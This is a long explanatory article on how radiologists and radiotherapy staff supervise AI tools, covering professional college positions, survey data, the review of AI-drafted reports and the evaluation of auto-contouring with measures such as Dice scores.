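Speaking for RANZCR in the Oncology News Australia piece, Slavotinek reminded doctors that "the brain works differently from the microchip". Radiologists tend to miss things because they are tired or distracted, or because they look at an abnormality without registering it. AI tends to fail when images are unlike those it trained on or when it lacks the clinical context. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, the two sets of errors overlap only partly.

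Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool each miss 10 cancers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 1 cancer in 100. If the radiologist accepts every result from the tool, the pair will miss 10, the same as the tool alone. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes how the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin introduced AI in 2023 to look for pulmonary embolisms on chest CT scans done for other reasons. Researchers compared more than 11,600 scans from four months before its introduction and the same four months a year later, and found that detection had risen from 0.35% of scans to 0.63%. However, the software alone detected only 66% of the embolisms that radiologists eventually diagnosed, and radiologists found the rest. The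 numbers are small, rising from about 20 patients to about 37 if the scans were evenly divided between the two periods, and something other than the AI may have changed between the two years.

The benefit lasts only while the radiologist keeps looking independently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started accepting its findings without checking them, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which. This argument for supervision therefore depends on how radiologists behave as well as on how good the tool is.

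### Someone to answer for the decision

AuntMinnie's *RANZCR issues final version of ethical AI guidelines* lists "responsibility for decisions made" among the college's nine principles. The American College of Radiology post also calls for radiologists to retain ultimate responsibility for diagnoses and recommendations. Many patients would also hold the doctor responsible. In a survey of 2,093 UK adults for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the largest group, 34%, said they would hold the doctor or other professional using the AI most responsible if AI-assisted reading of a scan missed a problem, compared with 24% for the hospital and 6% for the company that developed the AI.

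Even if a tool never made a mistake and the other reasons for supervising it largely disappeared, it would still need supervision because some treatment decisions depend on what the patient prefers. A man with a slow-growing prostate cancer, for example, might reasonably choose surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring, and he cannot decide between them from a scan result alone, even a perfect one. Someone has to explain the options, find out which risks he is willing to accept and take responsibility for the decision they reach.

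However, this does not establish that a specialist must review every output. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for automated blood counts that no doctor has checked individually. A named radiologist could similarly be responsible for an AI tool by choosing it, testing it and monitoring its results, which would put a human on the loop instead of in it. But this may be unfair to the doctor, who would be responsible for errors they had no chance to catch. Some members have told the Royal College of Radiologists that a clinician will always bear part of the responsibility. The college notes that others have proposed making the manufacturer solely liable when a tool works autonomously.

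### What the public wants

The Royal College of Radiologists supports its position with a poll it commissioned. It says that 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology in some capacity, as long as there was sufficient clinical oversight. The polling firm J.L. Partners surveyed 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points.

Asked which view was closest to their own, 39% of respondents in *The Future of AI in Healthcare* wanted the radiologist to examine the scan with AI as an aid, and 36% wanted the AI to work independently with a doctor checking its results afterwards. Another 13% wanted no AI, 7% didn't know, and 5% wanted the AI to work without a radiologist. The headline figure of 80% appears to be the sum of 39, 36 and 5. If so, it includes the people who wanted no oversight, and support for AI with oversight was 75%.

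Of the arguments against AI, respondents were most concerned that the doctors overseeing it might blindly follow an incorrect diagnosis or treatment.

The King's College London survey, which no radiologists' college commissioned, found opinion less settled. In March 2026 it asked people when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review, and they could choose more than one answer. Only 36% said a professional would always have to review the decision, ranging from 21% of those aged 18 to 24 to 47% of those aged 65 and over. 27% would accept no review for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 23% would accept it once AI had proved as accurate as professionals. The question covered healthcare in general, so people might be stricter about a cancer scan. Still, many of them seem to want supervision because they doubt the tools, and they might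 change their minds if those doubts were answered, whereas RANZCR's position is less open to that kind of change.

### Delay where specialists are scarce

If a specialist must review every result, patients have to wait for one. The Royal College of Radiologists reports a persistent 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK and says the shortfall delays diagnosis and treatment. In a town with no radiologist, patients may get no report unless they can receive an unreviewed AI report.

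One reply is that AI can save time even when specialists supervise it. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the number of scans rose by 16% while the speed of diagnosis held steady. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month, and patient mortality did not change. But the radiologists were also overruling the AI less often by then, so some of the extra capacity may have come from checking its work less closely.

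Departments could also divide the reviewing by seniority. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes interviews with and observations of 18 radiologists at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya. The radiologists imagined AI sending scans with positive findings to senior colleagues and normal ones to juniors for verification. A person would still review each scan, and the most experienced radiologists would be kept for the hardest ones.

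Neither reply helps a hospital that has no radiologist and cannot reach one remotely. There, the harm from AI errors has to be weighed against the harm from having no diagnosis, and a blanket ban on unreviewed reports rules them out without that comparison. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts in its polling report that planning must include how autonomous AI might support departments, given the gap between demand and staff.

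### When review makes a good result worse

A reviewer can correct a tool's errors but can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a specialist corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct results. The specialist removes 30 errors and adds about 10, leaving about 30. If a better tool is wrong in only 10 of the 1,000 cases, the same specialist removes 6 errors and again adds about 10, leaving about 14, which is more than if nobody had reviewed the results.

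Review reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *o* is the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly overrules. As *e* shrinks, the reviewer has to be more careful about overruling the tool.

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, two researchers in medical AI, argued in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. Rajpurkar says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". In one of the models he and Topol propose, AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. For example, a screening system might clear normal scans and pass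 only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

Rajpurkar says that complete automation is not optimal either, and they want hospitals to test the new arrangements in pilot programmes first. The arithmetic also counts all errors equally, although catching one missed cancer may be worth several unnecessary follow-up scans. A department can use the formula only if it knows how often the tool errs on the department's own patients, which the developer's figures may not show.

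### The colleges' own interest

The colleges represent people whose work autonomous AI might replace. The Royal College of Radiologists assures its members that patients want AI "to assist, not replace, you". In one submission, the American College of Radiology asked the US health department for both stronger AI regulation and action on payment policy. These interests are a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't show that the colleges are wrong.

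Employers have interests too, such as protecting their budgets. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, was prepared to start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once the rules allowed it. This would save money as radiologists become more expensive. The Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in those hospitals and have jobs to protect, replied that technology should strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it.

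The threat to radiologists' jobs looks modest for now. The UK is short of them, and Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) notes that their number in the United States has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace them. Caution also has some support outside the specialty, though the evidence is weak because it comes from a courteous letter between colleges. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons had been invited to comment on the draft paper on autonomous AI, and its *RANZCR Letter on Artificial Intelligence* calls it essential to evaluate the risks to patients carefully.

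The colleges differ in whether they have said what would change their minds. In an earlier letter to the FDA, quoted in AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America opposed autonomous AI "at this time". They wanted assurance that it would be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, including at using context and noticing secondary findings. The Royal College of Radiologists says that autonomous AI could in time play a greater role and that large UK trials are exploring this, so evidence could change either position. RANZCR has set no such condition, so it cannot base its case on the tools' current faults. It has to rely mainly on the need for someone to be accountable for the decision, and it would still have to explain why that person must review every case.

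## What must a radiologist check before signing a report made with AI?

A radiologist who signs a report vouches for all of it, including anything AI wrote. The US and UK colleges spread their advice on reviewing a single case over several documents, which together give a fairly clear sequence. The radiologist checks that the tool suits the scan, reads the images, compares the AI's output with that reading, settles any disagreement and then signs.

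### Whether the tool suits the scan

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, would restrict AI to its approved and intended use. For a single case, this means checking the patient and the scan against the instructions for use. Age limits are easy to overlook. In the United States, a2z Radiology AI (2026) has FDA clearance for three triage devices that read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis in adults aged 22 and over. The company's European report-drafting tool accepts adults from the age of 18, so a 20-year-old is old enough for the European tool but too young for the American devices. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* has an appendix on misdiagnosis in children when staff use AI outside its intended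 use.

Radiologists don't have time to look up the instructions for every scan, so the department's software should do most of this filtering. The ACR recommends that a practice record which scans its system sends to each tool and which patients the tool excludes. The radiologist still has to watch for exceptions, such as a child scanned under an adult protocol.

The radiologist also needs to know which abnormalities the tool looked for. The Royal College of Radiologists wants every AI result to list them, with the tool's sensitivity and specificity for each. If the list for a head CT contains only bleeding, skull fracture and stroke, a negative result is not evidence against a brain tumour.

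A missing AI result does not mean the scan is negative, because the software may still be processing the images or may have rejected them for poor quality or an unsupported format. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to display which of these has happened. The Royal College of Radiologists wants scans kept off the reporting list until the AI has finished, and considers the message confirming that it has finished essential for patient safety.

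### Reading the images

The radiologist has to read the whole scan, not just the areas the AI has marked. In draft reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists tells people writing reports to answer the stated and implied clinical questions, judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis, and review neighbouring organs. For example, a CT scan for a kidney stone also shows the bottom of the lungs, where a tool that detects stones will not mark a nodule.

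The radiologist can read the images before or after seeing the AI's output. Reading first lets them form their own opinion to compare with the output. Seeing the output first may draw their attention to something they would have missed, and it saves more time if the output is a draft report. But it can also anchor them, so that they stop searching once they have found what the AI described.

The Royal College of Radiologists wants trainees to form their own interpretation before they see any AI analysis, partly because they are still learning to find abnormalities. For qualified radiologists, it requires only that the AI's results be ready before they start reading, and lets them choose whether to look at those results before or after interpreting the images.

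Radiologists can read a scan before seeing the AI's output only if the software can hide that output. If the AI's marks are on a separate layer, the radiologist can switch them off. Some systems instead send a "secondary capture", a copy of the image with the marks permanently embedded. The college warns that a trainee cannot "unsee" these marks, but it accepts secondary captures for now. The college also wants the worklist to show the abnormalities the AI has found, so that radiologists can sort scans by them. A radiologist who opens a scan labelled "haemorrhage" already knows the AI's result, even with the marks switched off.

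A drafted report saves less time if the radiologist reads the scan before opening the draft, because they have already done most of the interpretation, but they still avoid dictating the report from scratch. Reading the scan first seems safer until trials compare the two orders on errors as well as speed, though a department that adopted the tool to get through more scans may be reluctant to require it.

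The AI's result occasionally arrives after the radiologist has finished the report. The college says the radiologist may then want to review the images and amend the report, but should reassess the findings independently.

### Settling disagreements and signing

If the AI marks something the radiologist did not see, the radiologist looks at the area again, in other views and on earlier scans, before accepting or rejecting the mark. The absence of an AI mark is a weak reason to dismiss a finding the radiologist has seen, because a tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses one abnormality in ten, and a tool not designed to find that type of abnormality will miss nearly every case.

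The ACR asks practices to consider whether reports should mention the AI's output and whether the radiologist agreed with it. Where state law or local policy requires this, a useful entry gives the reason for any disagreement. For example, a report might say, "AI marked possible bleeding in the left frontal lobe. This is calcification, unchanged since the CT of 2023." The next person to open the scan can then see why the radiologist rejected the mark. Recording every trivial disagreement would slow reporting, as the radiologist who complained about stroke software found. Where no rule applies, a department could reasonably record only the disagreements that might affect treatment.

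Last, the radiologist must check the finished text, because software may have added to it since they looked at the images. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the company's program drafts the report's conclusion from the radiologist's dictated findings and adds a standard recommendation when a finding such as a lung nodule needs follow-up. The radiologist has to confirm that the conclusion matches the findings and that the recommendation suits the patient, since a follow-up scan in a year may be pointless for someone who is dying of another disease.

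### When AI output may leave the radiologist's screen

The ACR wants a qualified end-user to incorporate AI output into the normal report before anyone communicates it or stores it permanently. Without this step, a tool might mark the shadow of a nipple on a chest X-ray as a lung nodule, and the mark would go straight into the patient's record. Another doctor may then order an unnecessary CT, or the patient may read about the nodule online, before a radiologist has dismissed it. The record may also contradict itself later, with a nodule in the AI's output and none in the signed report.

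Some common arrangements make this advice hard to follow. In the workflow that the Royal College of Radiologists describes, the AI system sends its marked images to the hospital's image archive before the radiologist starts reading. To follow both colleges' advice, a department would have to treat those images as provisional, hide them from staff outside radiology, and decide which to delete after the radiologist signs. If it deleted all of them, it could not later measure how often the AI was wrong. The department could keep AI output in a separate database for monitoring, but the ACR does not say whether its advice on permanent storage allows this.

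Waiting for a signed report could harm a patient with bleeding inside the skull. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers that the AI move the scan up the worklist, without sending its own diagnosis to the ward, so that a radiologist reads the scan sooner and decides whether to send an urgent alert.

This is also the proper role of a triage tool, unless a practice has made the informed "off-label" decision that the ACR expects before anyone uses one for diagnosis. A study at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago shows how different the two uses are. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (*JAMA Network Open*, June 2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues used a system to screen 97,651 X-rays for unexpected, urgent pneumothorax, running it in the background without alerting the clinicians.

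The AI flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax on 56 of them. The flags were available in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and staff had to call the patient back six hours later. An earlier alert might have prevented this.

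The system missed 9 of the 33 pneumothoraxes that met the study's criteria and led radiologists to contact the clinical team. The radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain. When the system is used for triage, the X-rays it misses wait their normal turn to be read. If a practice had treated unflagged X-rays as clear, no radiologist would have looked for those pneumothoraxes.

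### How a model drafts a report

The Northwestern system found pneumothorax by searching the text of reports that a generative model had drafted. The model's image encoder converts the X-ray into numbers that represent its features. Its text decoder, a small language model, then writes the report a piece at a time, basing each piece on the image features, the clinical details and the words already written.

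Huang and colleagues gave the model the current X-ray and one earlier examination, placed side by side in one square image. They also supplied the reason for the current examination, the type of X-ray, the type and timing of the earlier examination, and the radiologist's name, presumably so the draft would match that radiologist's style. The draft was usually ready within a few seconds, and the radiologist could open it as a template in the normal reporting software.

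This design explains several kinds of error. Both examinations must fit in a square image with 1,024 pixels on each side, whereas a single chest X-ray often has more than 2,000. Small details may therefore disappear before the model processes the image. The model also learns to write from radiologists' old reports, which are full of comparisons such as "unchanged since the previous examination", so it can produce the same phrase even if it never received an earlier scan.

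*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, describes a newer model that uses relevant earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's clinical history. This should reduce invented comparisons, but the model still cannot compare the scan with an earlier one held at another hospital unless someone has imported that earlier scan.

AI-drafted reports remain unreliable on details. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, says they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. They can also hallucinate, and they vary considerably. A draft can contain any of thousands of findings, each with its own location, severity and change over time, and the head of one company told Palmer that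 testing every finding would be infeasible. The radiologist may therefore be checking a kind of statement that nobody has tested the model on.

The table gives an example of each main type of error and the check most likely to find it.

| Error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | The draft describes a rib fracture that is not there | Find each abnormality in the draft on the images |
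| Omission | The draft does not mention a lung nodule | Read the whole scan independently |
| Wrong side | The draft puts a right-sided effusion on the left | Compare the side in the text with the side marker on the image |
| Wrong measurement | The draft gives a 12 mm nodule as 8 mm | Measure it again |
| Invented comparison | The draft says "unchanged" but there is no earlier scan | Open the earlier scan and confirm its date |

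Left-right errors are particularly easy to miss because a sentence with that one word wrong is still fluent and medically plausible. Chest X-rays also conventionally show the patient's right side on the viewer's left.

### One draft with two errors

Suppose a 67-year-old woman has had a cough for six weeks, and her doctor requests a chest X-ray. It is her first at this hospital. A model produces this draft:

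"The heart is normal in size. There is a small left pleural effusion, unchanged since the previous X-ray. There is no consolidation or pneumothorax."

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, often from pneumonia. The woman does have a small effusion on the left, her heart is normal, and she has neither consolidation nor a pneumothorax. The draft's statements about today's image are all correct, but it omits a 14 mm nodule near the top of her right lung, partly hidden behind the collarbone.

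A radiologist who only checked the draft sentence by sentence would miss the nodule, because the draft doesn't mention it. They would find it by reading the X-ray in their usual systematic way, including the area behind the collarbones. A separate nodule detector might also mark it, if the department had one.

To discover that the report's comparison with an earlier X-ray was invented, the radiologist has to open the patient's list of earlier examinations, which contains no previous X-ray. Studying today's X-ray would not be enough, because an effusion that has been there for years looks much the same as one that appeared last week. If the patient had an earlier X-ray at another hospital, the radiologist could request it and make a real comparison.

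Proofreading for grammar and style would have caught neither error, and both make the X-ray look less worrying than it is. "Unchanged" suggests that the effusion is old and perhaps harmless, but an effusion of unknown age together with a nodule raises the possibility of lung cancer. The corrected report would describe the nodule, state that no earlier imaging was available and probably recommend a CT scan.

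### What studies of drafted reports have found

In the Northwestern study, the most detailed of the recent ones, Huang and colleagues followed radiologists across a 12-hospital system between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before using it. The average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 15.5%, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds per X-ray. A control group that did not use the model showed no change over the period.

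For a typical chest X-ray, the radiologists made about 31 word changes for every 100 words in the draft, and for other X-rays about 63. Many of these may have been changes of style, so these counts don't measure how often a draft was medically wrong.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports for errors without knowing which half had been written with the model. They found no significant difference between the two halves in clinical accuracy or in how often reports contained omissions or extraneous content. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports written with the model and 16 of the 11,980 written without it.

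These results are reassuring, but they cannot rule out a small increase in serious errors. A review of 800 reports would probably miss an extra error that occurred once in a thousand, and radiologists issue corrections only for errors that somebody notices. The reviewers gave the same accuracy score in only 61.4% of cases. The study was not randomised, and several of its authors helped build the model and reported patent applications. The researchers suggest having two radiologists read the same X-rays, one editing a draft and the other writing a report independently, so that the two reports can be compared directly.

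Later figures suggest larger savings, but the evidence for them is weaker. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a Northwestern study of 52,230 CT scans, due for presentation at a conference in December 2025, in which reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter. Harrison.ai claims in a press release that reporting time fell by 49% in a pilot study, and that the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed when working alone. The drafts therefore also missed the other 37%, and a radiologist would benefit from the 63% only by recognising that the draft was right.

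The largest study comes from Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a November 2026 press release about the company's own research. The company ran its models on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists judged a random sample of the findings without knowing whether each came from the AI or the original report. They confirmed additional findings for all 50 conditions, about 40% more on average. The company says that clinically significant errors were no more common in the AI drafts than in the original reports.

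Even if those figures are right, they describe drafts that no radiologist had edited. A count of additional findings also leaves out whatever the AI missed. Some of the additional findings may be minor things the original radiologist saw but chose not to mention.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies also reports that radiologists using the models became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays. If efficiency means scans read per hour, the time per scan fell by about 21% and 24%. Speed alone cannot show whether radiologists saved that time by dictating less or by looking less carefully at the images. Hong worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

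### Whether regulators have cleared a drafting tool

Since the ACR wrote its parameter, the FDA has cleared a product built on a foundation model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the software, announced on 16 September, detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and shows where they are. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first of its kind. The software does not draft reports, so a radiologist uses it like any other detection tool.

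No model that drafts reports from images appears to have FDA clearance. Palmer wrote in June 2026 that the agency had authorised none. Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai have only breakthrough designations for such models. Harrison.ai received its designation in November, and according to its press release, only 16% of devices with the designation have ever received marketing authorisation.

In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and supports report drafting. In the United States, the company can sell only its triage tools. The certified software produces a structured list of findings, which the hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text. This makes invented sentences less likely than with a model that writes freely, but an item on the list can still be wrong. The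 company says the radiologist must independently review the complete scan.

American radiologists are already using drafting models on a large scale, under research protocols that an ethics board has approved. Mosaic Clinical Technologies says its investigational models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026. A radiologist in the United States who receives an AI draft should find out whether it comes from a study and, if so, what the protocol requires them to check or record.

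A public chatbot is not an acceptable substitute, because giving it a patient's details would breach the duty to protect privacy that RANZCR sets out. If a US hospital has chosen a model itself and identifiable patient data will be used to test or retrain it, the ACR recommends a privacy contract with the developer before use.

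## How are AI-drawn contours and AI-made treatment plans checked?

A mistake in a contour becomes part of the treatment plan, and the machine repeats it at every session, whereas a mistake in a radiology report does the patient no harm if a radiologist corrects it before anyone acts on it. Suppose a man is to receive 60 gray (the unit of radiation dose) to his prostate in 20 sessions of 3 gray, and the contour leaves out a corner of the gland. If that corner gets only 80% of the intended dose each time, it will receive 48 gray in total, which may be too little to destroy the cancer there.

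A wrong outline shifts the dose the same way at every session. Small positioning errors do less damage because they partly cancel out, as when a patient lies 2 mm too far to the left one day and 2 mm too far to the right the next. Staff who discover a wrong outline halfway through treatment can replan the remaining sessions, but they cannot undo the dose that a healthy organ has already received. Later checks of the plan may also miss the mistake because they rely on the same outline.

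### How the software draws an outline

Gianoli (2024) describes training a deep-learning model as optimisation, in which a computer adjusts the model's parameters to make its outlines match clinicians' outlines as closely as possible. On a new scan, the model typically scores each voxel for each organ, and the software turns the high-scoring voxels into a solid shape.

This process does not guarantee that the shape makes anatomical sense. The Royal College of Radiologists lists errors that a person drawing by hand would be unlikely to make, such as missing slices, holes in the middle of an organ, and stray pieces in a distant organ of similar brightness. Other errors come from the patient's anatomy, for example when a tumour has pushed the oesophagus aside, a metal hip has streaked the image, or the two kidneys are joined.

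AI contouring is particularly weak on small organs. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), an assessment of the software for the NHS, reports that outlines of the cochlea, the pituitary gland and the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, sometimes needed major edits or were unusable. One expert estimated that 90% to 95% of AI contours in the head and neck would be accurate, which would leave one or two to correct in a plan with 20 outlined structures.

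Some products outline target regions such as the prostate or groups of lymph nodes. But when the college wrote its guidance in November 2024, commercial systems did not outline the gross tumour volume (the tumour visible on the scan), so the oncologist still had to draw it.

### Who may approve a contour

In England, professional review of every contour is a condition of using the software. In 2023 NICE allowed the NHS to use nine products on those terms while their makers gathered more evidence. NICE promised to review the guidance within three years, by 27 September 2026. It has since given the guidance a new reference number, but its page still shows the original publication date and it does not appear to have published the outcome of a review, so the condition seems to still apply.

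The Royal College of Radiologists holds whoever approves a contour ultimately responsible for its clinical use. A department can delegate approval to radiographers, dosimetrists or medical physicists through its protocols under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017. Many departments already do this for organs at risk, to free up the oncologist's time.

The college is less clear about how delegation affects the oncologist's responsibility. Elsewhere, the same guidance says that clinical staff should approve every automatic contour "with the clinical oncologist taking ultimate responsibility". If a dosimetrist approves a wrong outline of the bladder, the two statements make different people responsible. One way to reconcile them is to hold the dosimetrist responsible for the outline and the oncologist for the plan as a whole. The journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists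 Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and 14 co-authors, 2026), gives overall responsibility to the approver. A department would do well to settle this in its written protocol before it starts using the software.

The college treats checking a contour as a different skill from drawing one, and wants staff to have extra training in it. Staff must also keep up their drawing skills so that they can recognise a correct contour and take over if the software fails. The college suggests that experienced staff contour some cases by hand, and that departments keep a set of faulty AI contours for new users to practise on.

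Reviewers also need protected time in their job plans. A hospital that buys the software to save time may be tempted to use all that time to treat more patients. The college warns that auto-contouring may not reduce clinicians' contouring time, because departments may use it to introduce more complex treatments.

### Checking one patient's contours

The reviewer first has to know whether the software suits the patient. Before introducing a system, the department should write down the system's scope of use: the structures, scans and patient groups the department has tested it on, and any exclusions, such as people with artificial hips.

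The outline also has to be of the right structure for the treatment. For stereotactic radiotherapy, which gives a few very high doses, UK departments outline the spinal cord itself when treating the spine, but the bony canal around it when treating elsewhere. An accurate outline of the cord would therefore be wrong for a patient having stereotactic treatment to the lung.

The Royal College of Radiologists advises starting with the target volumes and the organs closest to them, where an error would affect the dose most. The reviewer then checks each structure on every slice, viewing it from below, from the side and from the front. An outline may look reasonable on each horizontal slice but stop 2 cm too soon, which is much easier to see from the side. If the brightness setting is wrong, gas in the bowel can look like fat. If an MRI helped to define an organ, the reviewer should check the final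 outline on the main planning scan, in case the two scans are misaligned.

The college says that staff should need to edit an outline only if the change would affect the plan. A 3 mm error on the far side of the liver may make no difference, but the same error between the prostate and the rectum could matter a good deal, because the dose falls steeply there. The review should ideally happen before anyone makes the plan, so the reviewer has to predict where the dose will fall steeply. Millimetre accuracy matters in stereotactic treatment.

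The direction of the error also matters. If the outline of an organ at risk is too small, the part outside it may receive more dose than intended. If the outline is too large, the planner may hold dose back from the tumour to protect tissue that did not need protecting.

The college warns that some errors in AI contours are hard to see because the contours have smooth edges and plausible shapes. A reviewer may also judge an existing outline less critically than if they had drawn their own first. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) also point to automation bias and call for standardised quality assurance.

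To reduce this risk and show that a review took place, the college suggests checklists, a second reviewer, or renaming the contours after approval. Renaming the contours doesn't prove that anyone reviewed them. The college also suggests comparing the volume of the AI's outline with that of the approved one, which is more informative, though identical volumes could mean either that the software was right or that nobody looked. Colleagues can also discuss the accepted contours at peer review meetings, where oncologists examine one another's work.

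### What a Dice score measures

A department needs some way of judging the software across many patients, and the most familiar is the Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap. If A is the region the AI outlined and B is the region clinicians outlined, the score is:

2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the two volumes, and |A∩B| is the volume they share. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap.

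Suppose the true target is 100 cm³, and the AI omits 5 cm³ of it but adds nothing. The Dice score is 2 × 95 / (95 + 100), or about 0.97, which looks excellent. By comparison, Heilemann, Buschmann and colleagues tested three products for *Clinical Implementation and Evaluation of Auto-Segmentation Tools for Multi-Site Contouring in Radiotherapy* (2023) and found average scores between 0.74 and 0.80 for organs at risk.

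Whether a Dice score of 0.97 is good enough depends on where the missing 5 cm³ lies. If the target is a sphere, the score would be the same whether the AI omitted a layer half a millimetre thick from the whole surface or a cap nearly 8 mm deep at its centre from one side. Planners add a margin around the target to allow for movement and other uncertainties. A 5 mm margin would easily cover the thin layer, but the tip of the cap would lie almost 3 mm outside it and might be underdosed at every session.

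Other geometric measures can distinguish the layer from the cap. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, so it would be about 0.5 mm for the layer and 8 mm for the cap. It can also be large because of a trivial difference, such as a small airway branch that only one of two lung outlines includes. The surface Dice score measures how much of the two surfaces lies within a chosen distance of each other, and added path length estimates how much of the outline someone would have to redraw.

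All these measures treat the clinicians' outline as correct, although two oncologists rarely draw identical outlines. If their outlines typically score 0.85 against each other, an AI contour that scores 0.85 against one of them may be as good as theirs. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore suggests judging the software against the usual variation between clinicians. It also notes that there is no agreed threshold for an acceptable score.

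### Dose, time and clinicians' ratings

A dosimetric test measures something closer to what matters for the patient. Staff make a plan from the AI's outline and calculate the dose that plan would give to the region the clinicians outlined. In the sphere example, this would reveal any underdosing of the missing cap. The test takes longer than calculating a Dice score, and it needs more patients because tumours vary in shape and position.

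| Type of measure | How a department obtains it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Compares the AI's outline with a clinician's | Whether the difference affects the dose |
| Dosimetric | Plans on the AI's outline and calculates the dose to the clinician's | Mistakes in the clinician's own outline |
| Time-based | Compares drawing by hand with checking and editing | Whether the checking was thorough |
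| Clinician-rated | Asks clinicians to grade contours or guess which are the AI's | Errors that the raters overlook |

Measuring the time a product saves helps a hospital decide whether to buy it. NICE calculated that, if a senior radiographer does the contouring, the most expensive product, at £50 per plan, would have to save about 47 minutes per plan to pay for itself, and the cheapest, at £4, about four minutes. Time spent on review should be subtracted from the saving, but this creates an incentive to check less carefully, since that is the quickest way to increase the measured saving.

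Clinicians' ratings reflect what happens in practice, and the physicians and physicists in the 2023 study considered them the most relevant measure. Ratings from different studies are hard to compare, though. An abstract in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the annual congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), describes a search that found 132 studies in which clinicians rated AI contours. The studies used 126 different scales, and researchers had reused only three word for word. "Acceptable" may therefore mean that a contour needs no editing in one study and a little in another.

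Some researchers instead mix AI contours with manual ones and ask clinicians to tell them apart. If the clinicians are right only half the time, they can't distinguish the two, but that doesn't show that either is correct. Deliberately adding errors is a better test of how carefully people review, because the researchers know which errors there are to find.

The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to combine geometric, dosimetric and visual tests during commissioning, radiotherapy's form of local acceptance testing before first use. It recommends at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including some patients with unusual anatomy. These tests should reveal an organ that the software usually draws badly, but they may well miss a rare failure. If the software goes badly wrong in one patient in 50, a random sample of 20 patients has about a two-in-three chance of including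 no such failure. Someone therefore still has to look at every patient's contours after the software has passed its tests.

### What the studies show about editing and dose

NICE found 79 studies of the products it assessed, though 52 were only conference abstracts. Most AI contours were ready to use or needed only minor edits, and contouring was consistently quicker, even including review time. NICE concluded that AI contouring with professional review was likely to be clinically equivalent to manual contouring. It still asked for more evidence on how much editing the contours needed, what errors occurred and how the software affected the dose.

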